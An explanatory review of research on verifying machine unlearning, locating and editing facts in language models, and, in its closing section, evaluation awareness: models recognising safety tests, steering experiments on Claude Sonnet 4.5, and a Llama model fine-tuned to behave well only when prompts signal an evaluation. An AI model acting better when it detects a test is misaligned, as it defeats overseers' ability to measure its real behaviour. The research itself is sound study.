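In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on this comparison, Gao and colleagues let each unlearning method change only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, training on random labels still reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept 93.4 per cent accuracy on the others. The earlier layers were unchanged, so a method can get a perfect result on the standard test without removing anything from those layers.

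Gao and colleagues also propose a remedy that ties each class's output weights to the average activation for that class. In the best case, it lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31 per cent, though the classifier then labelled 13 per cent of the forgotten class correctly. They consider it an advantage to fall below the 77 per cent that the probe reached on the retrained network. By the usual standard, the remedy overshoots, because aeroplanes are harder for the probe to recognise in this network than in one that was never trained on them.

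Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how the same thing can happen in a language model. The last step turns the final activation $h$ into one score per token, $z = Wh + b$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. Suppose that a direction $v$ in the activations carries the forgotten fact, and that unlearning has adjusted $W$ until

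$$Wv = \lambda\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Moving $h$ along $v$ then adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the output, however much information the direction carries.

This proves only that a model could hide a fact in this way. To look for hidden facts, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder at each layer on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. One question, from a set of news articles, was what year a television presenter hosted Elton John's stag party. Three unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The decoder at layer 28 produced the right year, 2005, from all three. A single date could be a lucky guess, and the three results are not independent because the versions came from one original model. But the team found that the decoders could recover a substantial part of the forgotten material across several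 benchmarks.

### Patching between three models

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes a causal test that does not require training probes. The Unlearning Depth Score uses three models: the full model, trained on all the data; the retrained model, trained without the forget set; and the unlearned model.

The researchers first give the full model a question and the beginning of the answer, for example that the author "predominantly writes in the genre of", and record the log-probability of "historical fiction". They then repeat the run, but at one layer they insert the retrained model's activations at the positions from which the full model predicts those words. The remaining layers run as usual. If the full model had information at that layer which the retrained model lacks, the log-probability falls. For layer $l$ this baseline drop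 is

$$\Delta_l^{(1)} = \log p_{\text{full}} - \log p_{\text{retrained activations at } l}$$

averaged over the tokens of the answer. Layers with a drop of 0.05 or less are left out.

The second stage is the same except that the activations come from the unlearned model, which gives a drop of $\Delta_l^{(2)}$. If unlearning removed the fact at that layer, these activations should do as much harm as the retrained model's. If it removed nothing, the full model should still predict "historical fiction". The layer erasure ratio expresses this on a scale from 0 to 1:

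$$\text{LER}_l = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta_l^{(2)}}{\Delta_l^{(1)}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Clipping sets negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. The score for one fact is an average over layers, weighted by the baseline drop:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{(1)}\,\text{LER}_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{(1)}}$$

Here is an invented example with three layers:

| Layer | Baseline drop | Drop with unlearned model | Erasure ratio | Baseline drop × ratio |
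|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Third | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | | | 0.7 |

The score is 0.7/2.0 = 0.35, so by this measure about a third of the information is gone. An unweighted average of the ratios would be higher, at 0.53, because it would count the first layer, where the fact was completely erased, as much as the third, which held five times as much information about the fact.

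Lee and colleagues checked the scale on models trained on only part of the forget set. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained without a tenth of the set scored 0.15, and one trained without half of it scored 0.50. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave similar results.

The patches cover only the positions from which the model predicts the answer. At earlier positions, such as the author's name, the full model keeps its own activations, and its later layers can still retrieve the genre from there. This is presumably why patches at the lowest layers usually do little harm, and so the later layers get most of the weight in the score. The limited coverage also means that the score can miss knowledge that remains at earlier positions. If an unlearned model still encoded the genre at the author's name but no longer passed it on to the end of the sentence, the score would be high.

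### Twenty metrics compared

Lee and colleagues compared their score with 19 other metrics on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. First they used the AUC to measure how well each metric separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 that were not.

They then tested the stability of each metric on 150 unlearned models, produced by eight methods with various settings. One test stored the weights with less precision. The other gave the models one further pass of training on the forget set. If $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ is the resulting change in the metric for an unlearned model and $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ is the change for the retrained one, the stability is

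$$R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}} - \Delta_{\text{ret}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}| + |\Delta_{\text{ret}}|}$$

A model that really lacks the facts should learn them as fast as the retrained model does, which gives a value of 1. The team ran this test only on models that the metric had classed as unlearned, so a low value often means that the metric passed models whose knowledge was easy to restore.

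| Metric | Measures | Separation (AUC) | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | internals, by patching | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | internals, by decoding | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.902 |
| Extraction Strength | output | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Truth Ratio | output | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.542 |
| CKA | internals, by similarity | 0.648 | 0.026 | 0.051 |

Extraction Strength, the best of the output metrics, measures how much of an answer the model can complete by itself. Truth Ratio compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. The logit lens applies a model's output weights to an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two models represent the same inputs.

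Internal measures ranked first and second of the twenty, but another, CKA, ranked last, so looking inside a model doesn't by itself make a measurement better. CKA was also the worst at separating the models with known training data, with an AUC of 0.648, which is poor but better than guessing. Its overall score of 0.051 exaggerates how far it trails the other measures, because the score combines results using harmonic means, which a single low value can pull down almost to zero. CKA hardly changed when the weights lost precision (0.997), but it scored 0.013 on the relearning test.

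The logit lens overestimated how much unlearning had erased. In one model that had learned to reply "I don't know", the fact about historical fiction had an erasure score of 0.80 with the logit lens but 0.21 with patching. The logit lens indicated complete erasure from layer 7 to layer 13. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the activations into a form that the fixed output weights couldn't read but the full model's later layers could. The full model could not simply have retrieved the genre again from the author's name, because patching in the retrained model's layer 13 activations lowered the log-probability by 1.30, while patching in the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.30.

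The ranking warrants some caution. Lee and colleagues were testing their own metric, and they changed the stability formulas to penalise falls in a metric as well as rises. The comparison covers one small model and one benchmark of short facts. The patching score also has an advantage on the first test, because it measures distance from a retrained model and half of the 60 models were retrained models of the same kind. CKA used the same reference and did badly, so this advantage can't explain the whole result. More importantly, each of the 60 models had either learned the facts or never seen them. None had learned them and then stopped giving them, the case an unlearning metric most needs to detect.

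The score can also miss faults that an output test detects. In a comparison of the eight methods at their chosen settings, UNDIAL had the highest erasure score, 0.87. But it scored 0.09 on tests of whether a model's outputs reveal that an item was in its training data. A score of 1 on those tests would match the retrained model. NPO scored 0.88 on the same tests but only 0.62 for erasure, below the 0.77 threshold that best separates models with the facts from models without them.

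Averages can also hide differences between types of question. One model that had learned to reply "I don't know" scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other type, including names and titles. Its overall score was 0.076, and almost half of that came from the yes-or-no questions, which made up 21 of the 361.

### What similarity to a retrained model measures

CKA's last place matters because other researchers have used it to argue that unlearning fails. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are two models' activations for the same inputs, linear CKA is

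$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\, YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|\,\|YY^{\top}\|}$$

The matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the similarity of every pair of inputs as represented in the first model. CKA compares this matrix with the second model's and equals 1 if the two matrices have the same pattern.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used unlearning methods to remove 100 of the 1,000 classes from classifiers trained on ImageNet. Several unlearned models produced outputs close to those of a model retrained without those classes. But when the team compared activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), all the unlearned models resembled the original model more than the retrained one. The ranking of the methods also depended on whether the team used outputs or activations.

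Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, improved the comparison by retraining ten networks to show how much the results of retraining vary by chance. On pictures of the forgotten class, another retrained network had an average CKA of 0.800 with those ten. A network unlearned with SCRUB never labelled the forgotten class correctly and was 99 per cent accurate on the other classes, but its CKA with the ten was only 0.517.

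This shows that SCRUB didn't reproduce retraining, but not that the network still held the class. The original network, before any unlearning, had a CKA of 0.580, so by this measure SCRUB had moved it further from the target. UNSIR, a method that reduced accuracy on the remaining classes to 28 per cent, had a CKA of 0.017. Leftover knowledge and damage from unlearning can both make a model differ from a retrained one, and CKA doesn't distinguish between them. Yong and colleagues accept part of this limit, since they treat a value outside the normal range for retraining as evidence of a mismatch but don't treat a value inside it as proof of forgetting.

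### Models that hide facts by construction

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) invented 156 people and gave each a city of birth, chosen from twelve. He taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birth cities of 108 of these people, then tried to remove 48 of those facts. He also trained other copies of the models without the 48 facts, which provided the baseline missing from the comparison of metrics.

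He also made copies that suppressed the facts without removing them, by freezing the lower layers and applying unlearning only to the upper ones. The lower layers' activations were then identical to the original model's for every input, so any fact encoded there remained. A test that can't distinguish these suppressed copies from copies that were never taught the facts can't certify that a fact is gone.

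Accuracy failed this check. Kaleem compared the scores for the 48 people in the suppressed and never-taught copies, and the AUC was 0.52 to 0.55 for the original questions and 0.51 to 0.58 for paraphrases. The internal tests did better. In the table, 0.5 means that a test couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never learned the facts. The NPO and RMU columns give results for Qwen3.

| Test | Suppressed copies, both models | NPO | RMU |
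|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81 to 0.91 | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.82 |

For the relearning test, Kaleem retaught a model half of the forgotten facts and measured its accuracy on the other half. The cities in the first half give no clue to those in the second, so any improvement on the second half must come from something the model had kept. As a control, Kaleem also taught the model facts about people who were not in its earlier training data, to account for any general effect of further training.

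The three tests agreed on the suppressed copies but not on real unlearning methods. After RMU, a probe could read the cities no better than it could in a model that had never learned them, yet the RMU model learned them much more easily than that model did. A researcher with only the probe would have concluded that the facts were gone. The evidence is weaker for NPO. With 48 people per model, a chance-level AUC has a standard error of about 0.06, so each value from 0.58 to 0.61 is less than two standard errors above 0.5. Kaleem treats an AUC of 0.58 on paraphrased questions as a failure to separate. But all three NPO runs on Qwen3 were above 0.5, and the two on GPT-2 gave 0.61 and 0.69.

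A behavioural test detected every unlearned model when Kaleem measured the log-probability of the correct city instead of accuracy. On Qwen3, this log-probability averaged −11.4 for the never-taught model and about −70 for the suppressed copies. A lack of training on a person would not explain such a low probability for that person's city. The AUC against the never-taught model was between 0.10 and 0.17 for all the unlearned models, further from 0.5 than many of the internal results.

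This test shows that someone has tampered with the answer, but not necessarily that the model still encodes it. To lower only the right city, a model would have to distinguish it from the other eleven. But a model could get the same result without that information by lowering all twelve cities for these people. Some of the fall was also general damage, since NPO lowered the answers for people no model had learned about by 10 to 17.

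### Readable and usable knowledge

Probes, decoders and the logit lens show what an observer can read from a model, but one objection is that the model itself may be unable to use this information. If nothing in the network turns a trace of historical fiction into an answer, it seems wrong to call the trace knowledge, and a developer who removed every such trace might damage the model for no benefit. The retrained classifier supports the objection, because a probe could recognise 77 per cent of a class that the network had never seen. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) provides a case from language models, in which researchers found a direction in the activations that marked memorised text. When they removed it, the local sign of memorisation disappeared, but the model still recited the text.

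The best evidence comes from tests that try to restore the behaviour. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, studied image classifiers that had learned a shortcut. In the Waterbirds dataset, most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water, so a classifier can use the background to identify the bird. They applied seven methods meant to break the link between bird and background. Probes gave nearly the same result for all seven. Within each type of bird, the probes identified the background with an average accuracy of 84.6 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent for the untreated classifier.

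Lu and Ji then located the direction that separates the two backgrounds within each type of bird. For each picture, they added twice its existing component along that direction and passed the result to the classifier's last layer. If the last layer no longer used the background, this should have little effect. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell by 3.0 points for a classifier retrained on balanced data and by between 7.1 and 28.2 points for the seven methods. Random directions had practically no effect.

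The largest fall was for a version of NegGrad+. Its errors on pictures with a mismatched background rose from 50 to 87 per cent, so the classifier had gone back to judging birds by their backgrounds. Nobody could have predicted this from the probe's results, because the probe detected the background about equally well after every method. The objection is therefore right that detecting information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. But the model can use some of the information a probe detects, and an intervention can identify which.

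The size of the effect is harder to interpret. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the average fall grew from 4.2 to 32.2 points as Lu and Ji increased the strength of the intervention, and there is no obvious strength to choose. Some of their numbers also conflict. For a method called DFR, they report that accuracy on the worst group fell only to 72 per cent. Since there are two possible answers, no group could then have an error rate above 28 per cent, but they report 55 per cent errors on mismatched pictures.

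In language models, readable traces appear to predict recovery. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured the information left in models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that it correlated strongly with the success of attempts to extract the forgotten material. A correlation across models doesn't show that the trace caused the extraction to succeed. An unlearning method that changes a model only slightly might leave a readable trace and, separately, something else that makes recovery easy.

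Kaleem's results with RMU raise the opposite problem, where a model can regain knowledge that a linear probe can't read. Reisizadeh and colleagues make a similar point about earlier linear probes, which had suggested that RMU worked well. Those probes only chose among a few answers, and decoders that could produce free text recovered much more. A low probe score may therefore mean that the probe was too simple, as it did for the black-and-white labels in Othello.

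The Unlearning Depth Score avoids part of this problem because it reads the unlearned model's activations with layers from the original model, before unlearning. But anyone who has the original model can ask it the question directly. A low score shows that the original model could use information left in the activations, not that the unlearned model could produce the answer. Relearning trains the unlearned model further and tests whether it recovers the knowledge, so the result is closer to what a developer needs to know before releasing the weights. If outsiders can only query the model, repeated questions and output probabilities are more relevant tests than relearning.

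## Where a fact is stored: causal tracing checked by editing

Unlearning would be easier if developers knew which weights held a fact, because they could change those and leave the rest alone. In 2022 a team reported that it had found where GPT models store facts such as the location of the Space Needle. It then checked this mechanistic claim behaviourally, by rewriting facts at that place. The edits worked, but a year later other researchers found that edits worked about as well in layers where the team's method had not located the fact.

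### Corrupting a name and restoring one activation

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and the researchers record every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the building's name, so the model loses track of which building it is and "Seattle" becomes less likely. In the last run they add the noise again but restore one clean activation, at one token and one layer. If $o$ is the right answer, the effect of the activation $h$ is

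$$\text{effect}(h) = P(o \mid \text{noise},\ h \text{ restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noise})$$

The team traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there.

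The researchers then restored the outputs of the MLP blocks and the attention heads separately. At the last token of the name, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well.

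### Writing a new fact into one MLP block

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the last weight matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a memory. A vector $k$ that identifies the subject goes in, and a vector $v = Wk$ that describes the subject comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers find its vector $k_*$ by averaging over short random texts that end with the name. They then search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and change the matrix to

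$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how the input vectors vary in ordinary text. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, as intended. For another subject with vector $k$, the output changes by $v_* - Wk_*$ times

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

This factor is 1 for the Space Needle and close to 0 for subjects whose vectors have little in common with it.

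The team tested the method on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements it compiled for this test. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the old answer should remain more probable.

| | New answer ahead | Same, reworded prompt | Similar subjects correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
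| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the new answers just as reliably but corrupted many facts about similar subjects. However, Meng and colleagues note that ROME changes a fact in one direction only, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle. *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post about the method, describes other limitations and warns that readers could infer too much from the paper's results.

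To support their account of how GPT-2 XL stores facts, Meng and colleagues edited the model at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name. They carried over best to reworded prompts at layer 18, close to layer 15, where the causal tracing effect peaked. The researchers concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

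That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether its result held for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. ROME edits this model at layer 6 by default, but many of the facts had their largest tracing effect at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit works by replacing a fact where it is stored, edits at layer 6 should work less well for those facts.

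The team edited each fact at nine layers, from the first to the last. If $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer, the rewrite score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.97 scores 0.95/0.98, or 0.97. For each fact and layer, the researchers compared this score with the tracing effect, measured as the share of the lost probability that restoring the activations recovered.

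At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions predicting the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6 per cent, and the two together 94.8 per cent.

The 94.7 per cent comes mostly from the last layer. ROME averaged more than 96 per cent at every other layer. The regression errors in the paper imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If eight layers averaged 0.98 and the last averaged 0, the differences between layers would explain about 94 per cent of that variation. So edits at the last layer probably failed almost every time. Nearly every edit at the other eight layers succeeded, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain.

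The ceiling doesn't account for the whole result, because the tracing effect was also a poor predictor on harder measures. On reworded prompts, the layer alone explained 27.9 per cent of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 30.3 per cent. Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks, in case injecting a false answer was the wrong comparison. The table gives the share of variance in the rewrite score explained by the layer alone and by the layer and the tracing effect together.

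| Task | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Inject a false answer | 94.7% → 94.8% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| Restore the answer the model gave under noise | 29.4% → 31.0% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Erase the right answer | 85.7% → 85.8% | 69.8% → 70.0% |
| Strengthen the right answer | 88.0% → 88.0% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
| Force the right answer despite noise | 42.2% → 42.5% | 63.4% → 66.6% |

The largest gain was 3.2 points, on the task most similar to causal tracing, since both add the same noise to the subject. Nobody would want that edit in practice. Tracing added almost nothing when the task was to erase a fact, which is closer to what unlearning requires.

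A successful edit is therefore hardly any evidence that a fact is stored in the edited layer. If we treat ROME's scores as success rates, edits succeed at least 96 per cent of the time in most layers, whether or not tracing locates the fact there. The likelihood ratio for a success is then at most 1/0.96, or 1.04, which is lower than the ratio for a second pass on the same benchmark in the invented example.

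### Carrying a fact and changing it

The failed correlation doesn't refute causal tracing either. Hase and colleagues argue that where a fact is carried and where to edit it are different questions. Tracing can show that an activation carries the fact during a run, because restoring it lets the rest of the network produce "Seattle". The weights to change to get a different answer may be elsewhere. The activation at layer 15 depends on earlier layers, so weights at layer 5 may have supplied the fact. A change at layer 20 could still override it before it reaches the output.

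Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers, but the edits also succeeded at layers 1 and 25, which the conjecture doesn't cover. It is also unclear why later layers can use a fact that arrives at an unusual point. Both papers cite work by Zhao and colleagues on reordering a transformer's layers, but one cites it as evidence that reordering makes little difference and the other as evidence that it does great damage.

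The best layer to edit also depends on the purpose of the edit. Hase and colleagues found that editing later layers was generally better for keeping the subject's other properties intact, although editing earlier layers tended to do better on their other measures.

The editing experiments still support one part of the original account. Tracing had pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and on average ROME does work better there than at other tokens.

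### Edits that use a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit can succeed in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. They studied patches that change an activation along only one direction $v$. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two prompts, patching from A into B gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^{\top}h_A - v^{\top}h_B)\,v$$

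Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer but is dormant, because it is 0 on both prompts. Let $h_A = (1, 0)$, $h_B = (-1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patched activation is $(0, 1)$. The patch has made the second coordinate nonzero, and the answer changes through a pathway that the model used on neither prompt.

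Makelov and colleagues show that a patch of this kind is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit like ROME's. Such an edit can therefore work whether or not the edited weights store the fact. Their argument weakens the editing check more than it weakens causal tracing, which restores whole activations instead of a single direction.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem when studying truthfulness in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Steering those heads made the answers more truthful, while steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. On its own, this control would seem to confirm that the probes had located truthfulness in the selected heads.

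Wang and Veitch instead trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads then often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five matched the fine-tuned model, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. The steering experiment had apparently favoured the selected heads because the probes and the steering directions came from the same activations. The study covers one behaviour in one old model, but it shows that the reliability of a comparison with random locations depends on the quality of the edits.

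### Editing where the model looks facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply that the location of an edit does matter, but that causal tracing selects the wrong components. They build on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which describes how a model recalls a fact in three steps. The model adds information about the subject to the subject's activations, passes information about the question to the end of the prompt, and extracts the answer there, usually with attention heads. Guo and colleagues argue that selecting components by their effect on the output tends to pick out those that extract the answer. Editing these components leaves the fact in the activations, where the model may still use it when a question has a different format.

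They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find where the models look up the sport, they trained probes at every layer and chose the MLP blocks in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose rapidly. They then fine-tuned only those blocks to assign 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport, and compared the results with those from editing components chosen by causal tracing, which had about the same number of trainable weights.

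When the researchers made the question multiple choice, only the edits to the lookup blocks still worked to a meaningful extent, with accuracy more than 40 per cent higher than the other methods'. They also ran a relearning test like Kaleem's, holding back half of the athletes. The models recovered about 20 per cent of the forgotten answers after edits to the lookup blocks, and up to 63 per cent after tracing-based edits. After the tracing-based edits, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

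The probe result is the least independent of the three because the researchers had also used probes to choose the lookup blocks. The multiple-choice and relearning tests don't have this weakness, but they have other limits. When the researchers reassigned every athlete in a sport, most methods did about equally well. On CounterFact, the lookup edits again did best on multiple-choice questions, but the relearning test couldn't separate the methods because none of the models recovered the facts.

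Guo and colleagues support the 2023 result, finding that edits based on causal tracing are often no better than changing the whole model. Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether an edit changed the answer, which nearly every edit did, while Guo and colleagues tested whether the change survived a new format and further training. Methods that look identical on the edited prompt can differ a great deal on Guo and colleagues' tests, so the choice of location may affect whether an edit is durable, even though it hardly affects whether the edit works immediately.

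### Tracing in more recent models

Researchers still use causal tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026) chooses the seven consecutive layers with the largest combined effect in each model. However, *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that selecting individual neurons gave better edits than tracing-based methods, which often altered similar but unrelated facts.

The traced layer can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one prompt, and to layers 12 and 20 with two others. For the Space Needle's location, the traced layer moved from 18 to 14. These are only two landmarks, but if other facts behave the same way, unreliable traces may partly explain the lack of correlation between tracing and editing, because a measure that varies this much with wording can't correlate closely with another.

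Unreliable traces can't be the whole explanation. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In both, causal tracing agreed closely with gradient-based attribution and with the effects of removing MLP blocks. In one model, LLaDA, the tracing effect and the success of edits had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had declined. These correlations compare averages across a small number of layer groups, so they don't test individual facts as Hase and colleagues did. But the Dream result shows that three methods can agree on where a model recalls facts and still predict poorly where an edit will work.

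### Facts placed in known weights

Nobody knows which weights store a fact in an ordinary model, so researchers can usually compare a localisation method only with other localisation methods. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the weights before the model learned the facts. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only a random 5 per cent of the weights in most of the network.

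They then applied unlearning methods to three of the groups and measured how well the size or direction of the changes distinguished the weights that held the facts from the rest. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method suppressed the answers well, but its AUC was 0.515, hardly better than guessing. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, was the least effective at suppressing the answers. Unlearning restricted to the correct weights had an AUC of 0.915. Models treated this way also leaked the fewest email addresses after further training on other people's details, though the best existing method did equally well for phone and licence numbers.

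The experiment supports Guo and colleagues' view that editing the right weights can make a change more durable. But the successful version also used a different training objective from the methods it outperformed, so location may not explain all of its advantage. The test also puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because AlphaEdit edits whole matrices in selected layers and the researchers had scattered the facts at random through nearly all the layers. Ordinary training may concentrate a fact more than that, or spread it over so many weights that no small set holds it.

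## Good behaviour in tests: checking whether the model recognised the test

Developers also test how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm. For example, they let it read a fictional company's emails and see whether it deletes incriminating files. A model that leaves the files alone may be trustworthy, or it may have recognised the scenario as a test and behaved better than it would at a real company. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It can produce a shared error, because more scenarios of the same kind will probably look like tests too.

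Anthropic ran into this problem with two of its models. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained its low rates of deception, as Fortune (2025) reported. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests. The set consisted of many variants of just three scenarios, about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes, according to an Anthropic passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In all three, the model often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic therefore expected that the model had also recognised the test in the variants where it didn't write this.

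### Why more tests of the same kind don't help

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$ be the probability that a model with disposition $\theta$ takes action $a$, where $h$ is the conversation so far and $z$ is any signal that correlates with being in a test, such as the style of the prompt. A set of tests can't distinguish two dispositions $\theta$ and $\theta'$ if

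$$P_{\theta}(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

for every record of results $D$ that the tests can produce. This is true of a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only when $z$ indicates a test. Further tests don't separate them as long as every test carries the signal. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to comply fully when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation but not in equivalent situations without that signal.

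Part of this result applies to any model, since a finite number of tests never determines behaviour in untested situations. Researchers normally hope that untested situations resemble the tested ones, but the two differ systematically if the model responds to signs of testing. A model can meet the definition without intending to deceive, for example by overfitting to the style of test prompts. Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, and it gives researchers more reason to worry if the model recognised the test.

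### Weakening "this is a test" in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, describes a check for this inside the model. Anthropic looked for directions in the activations that represent "this is a test", weakened them by steering, and reran the tests.

The main test consisted of 100 invented scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, took a harmful action in about 11 per cent of them, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But in over 80 per cent of them, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 11 per cent of the scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of the 100, the probability that it would misbehave in none of them would be $0.89^{100}$, or about one in 115,000. If it recognised 80, the probability would be $0.89^{20}$,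 or about one in ten.

To find suitable directions, Anthropic compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into features. During training, four features had become more active on the tests but hardly changed on ordinary documents. Anthropic labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On the 100 scenarios, it measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so they couldn't reflect the model's later remarks about testing.

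The team added six related features and four directions computed from pairs of sentences. One direction was the difference between the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting it should make the model treat a scenario as less fictional. Anthropic subtracted one direction at a time, at every token.

| Test | Responses that mention a test | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions, most effective steering |
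|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8 to 9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Chances to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 scenarios, all 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Most left the rate of harmful actions at zero or raised it to between 1 and 5 per cent. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features with the same vector length as the chosen ones. These reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no harmful actions.

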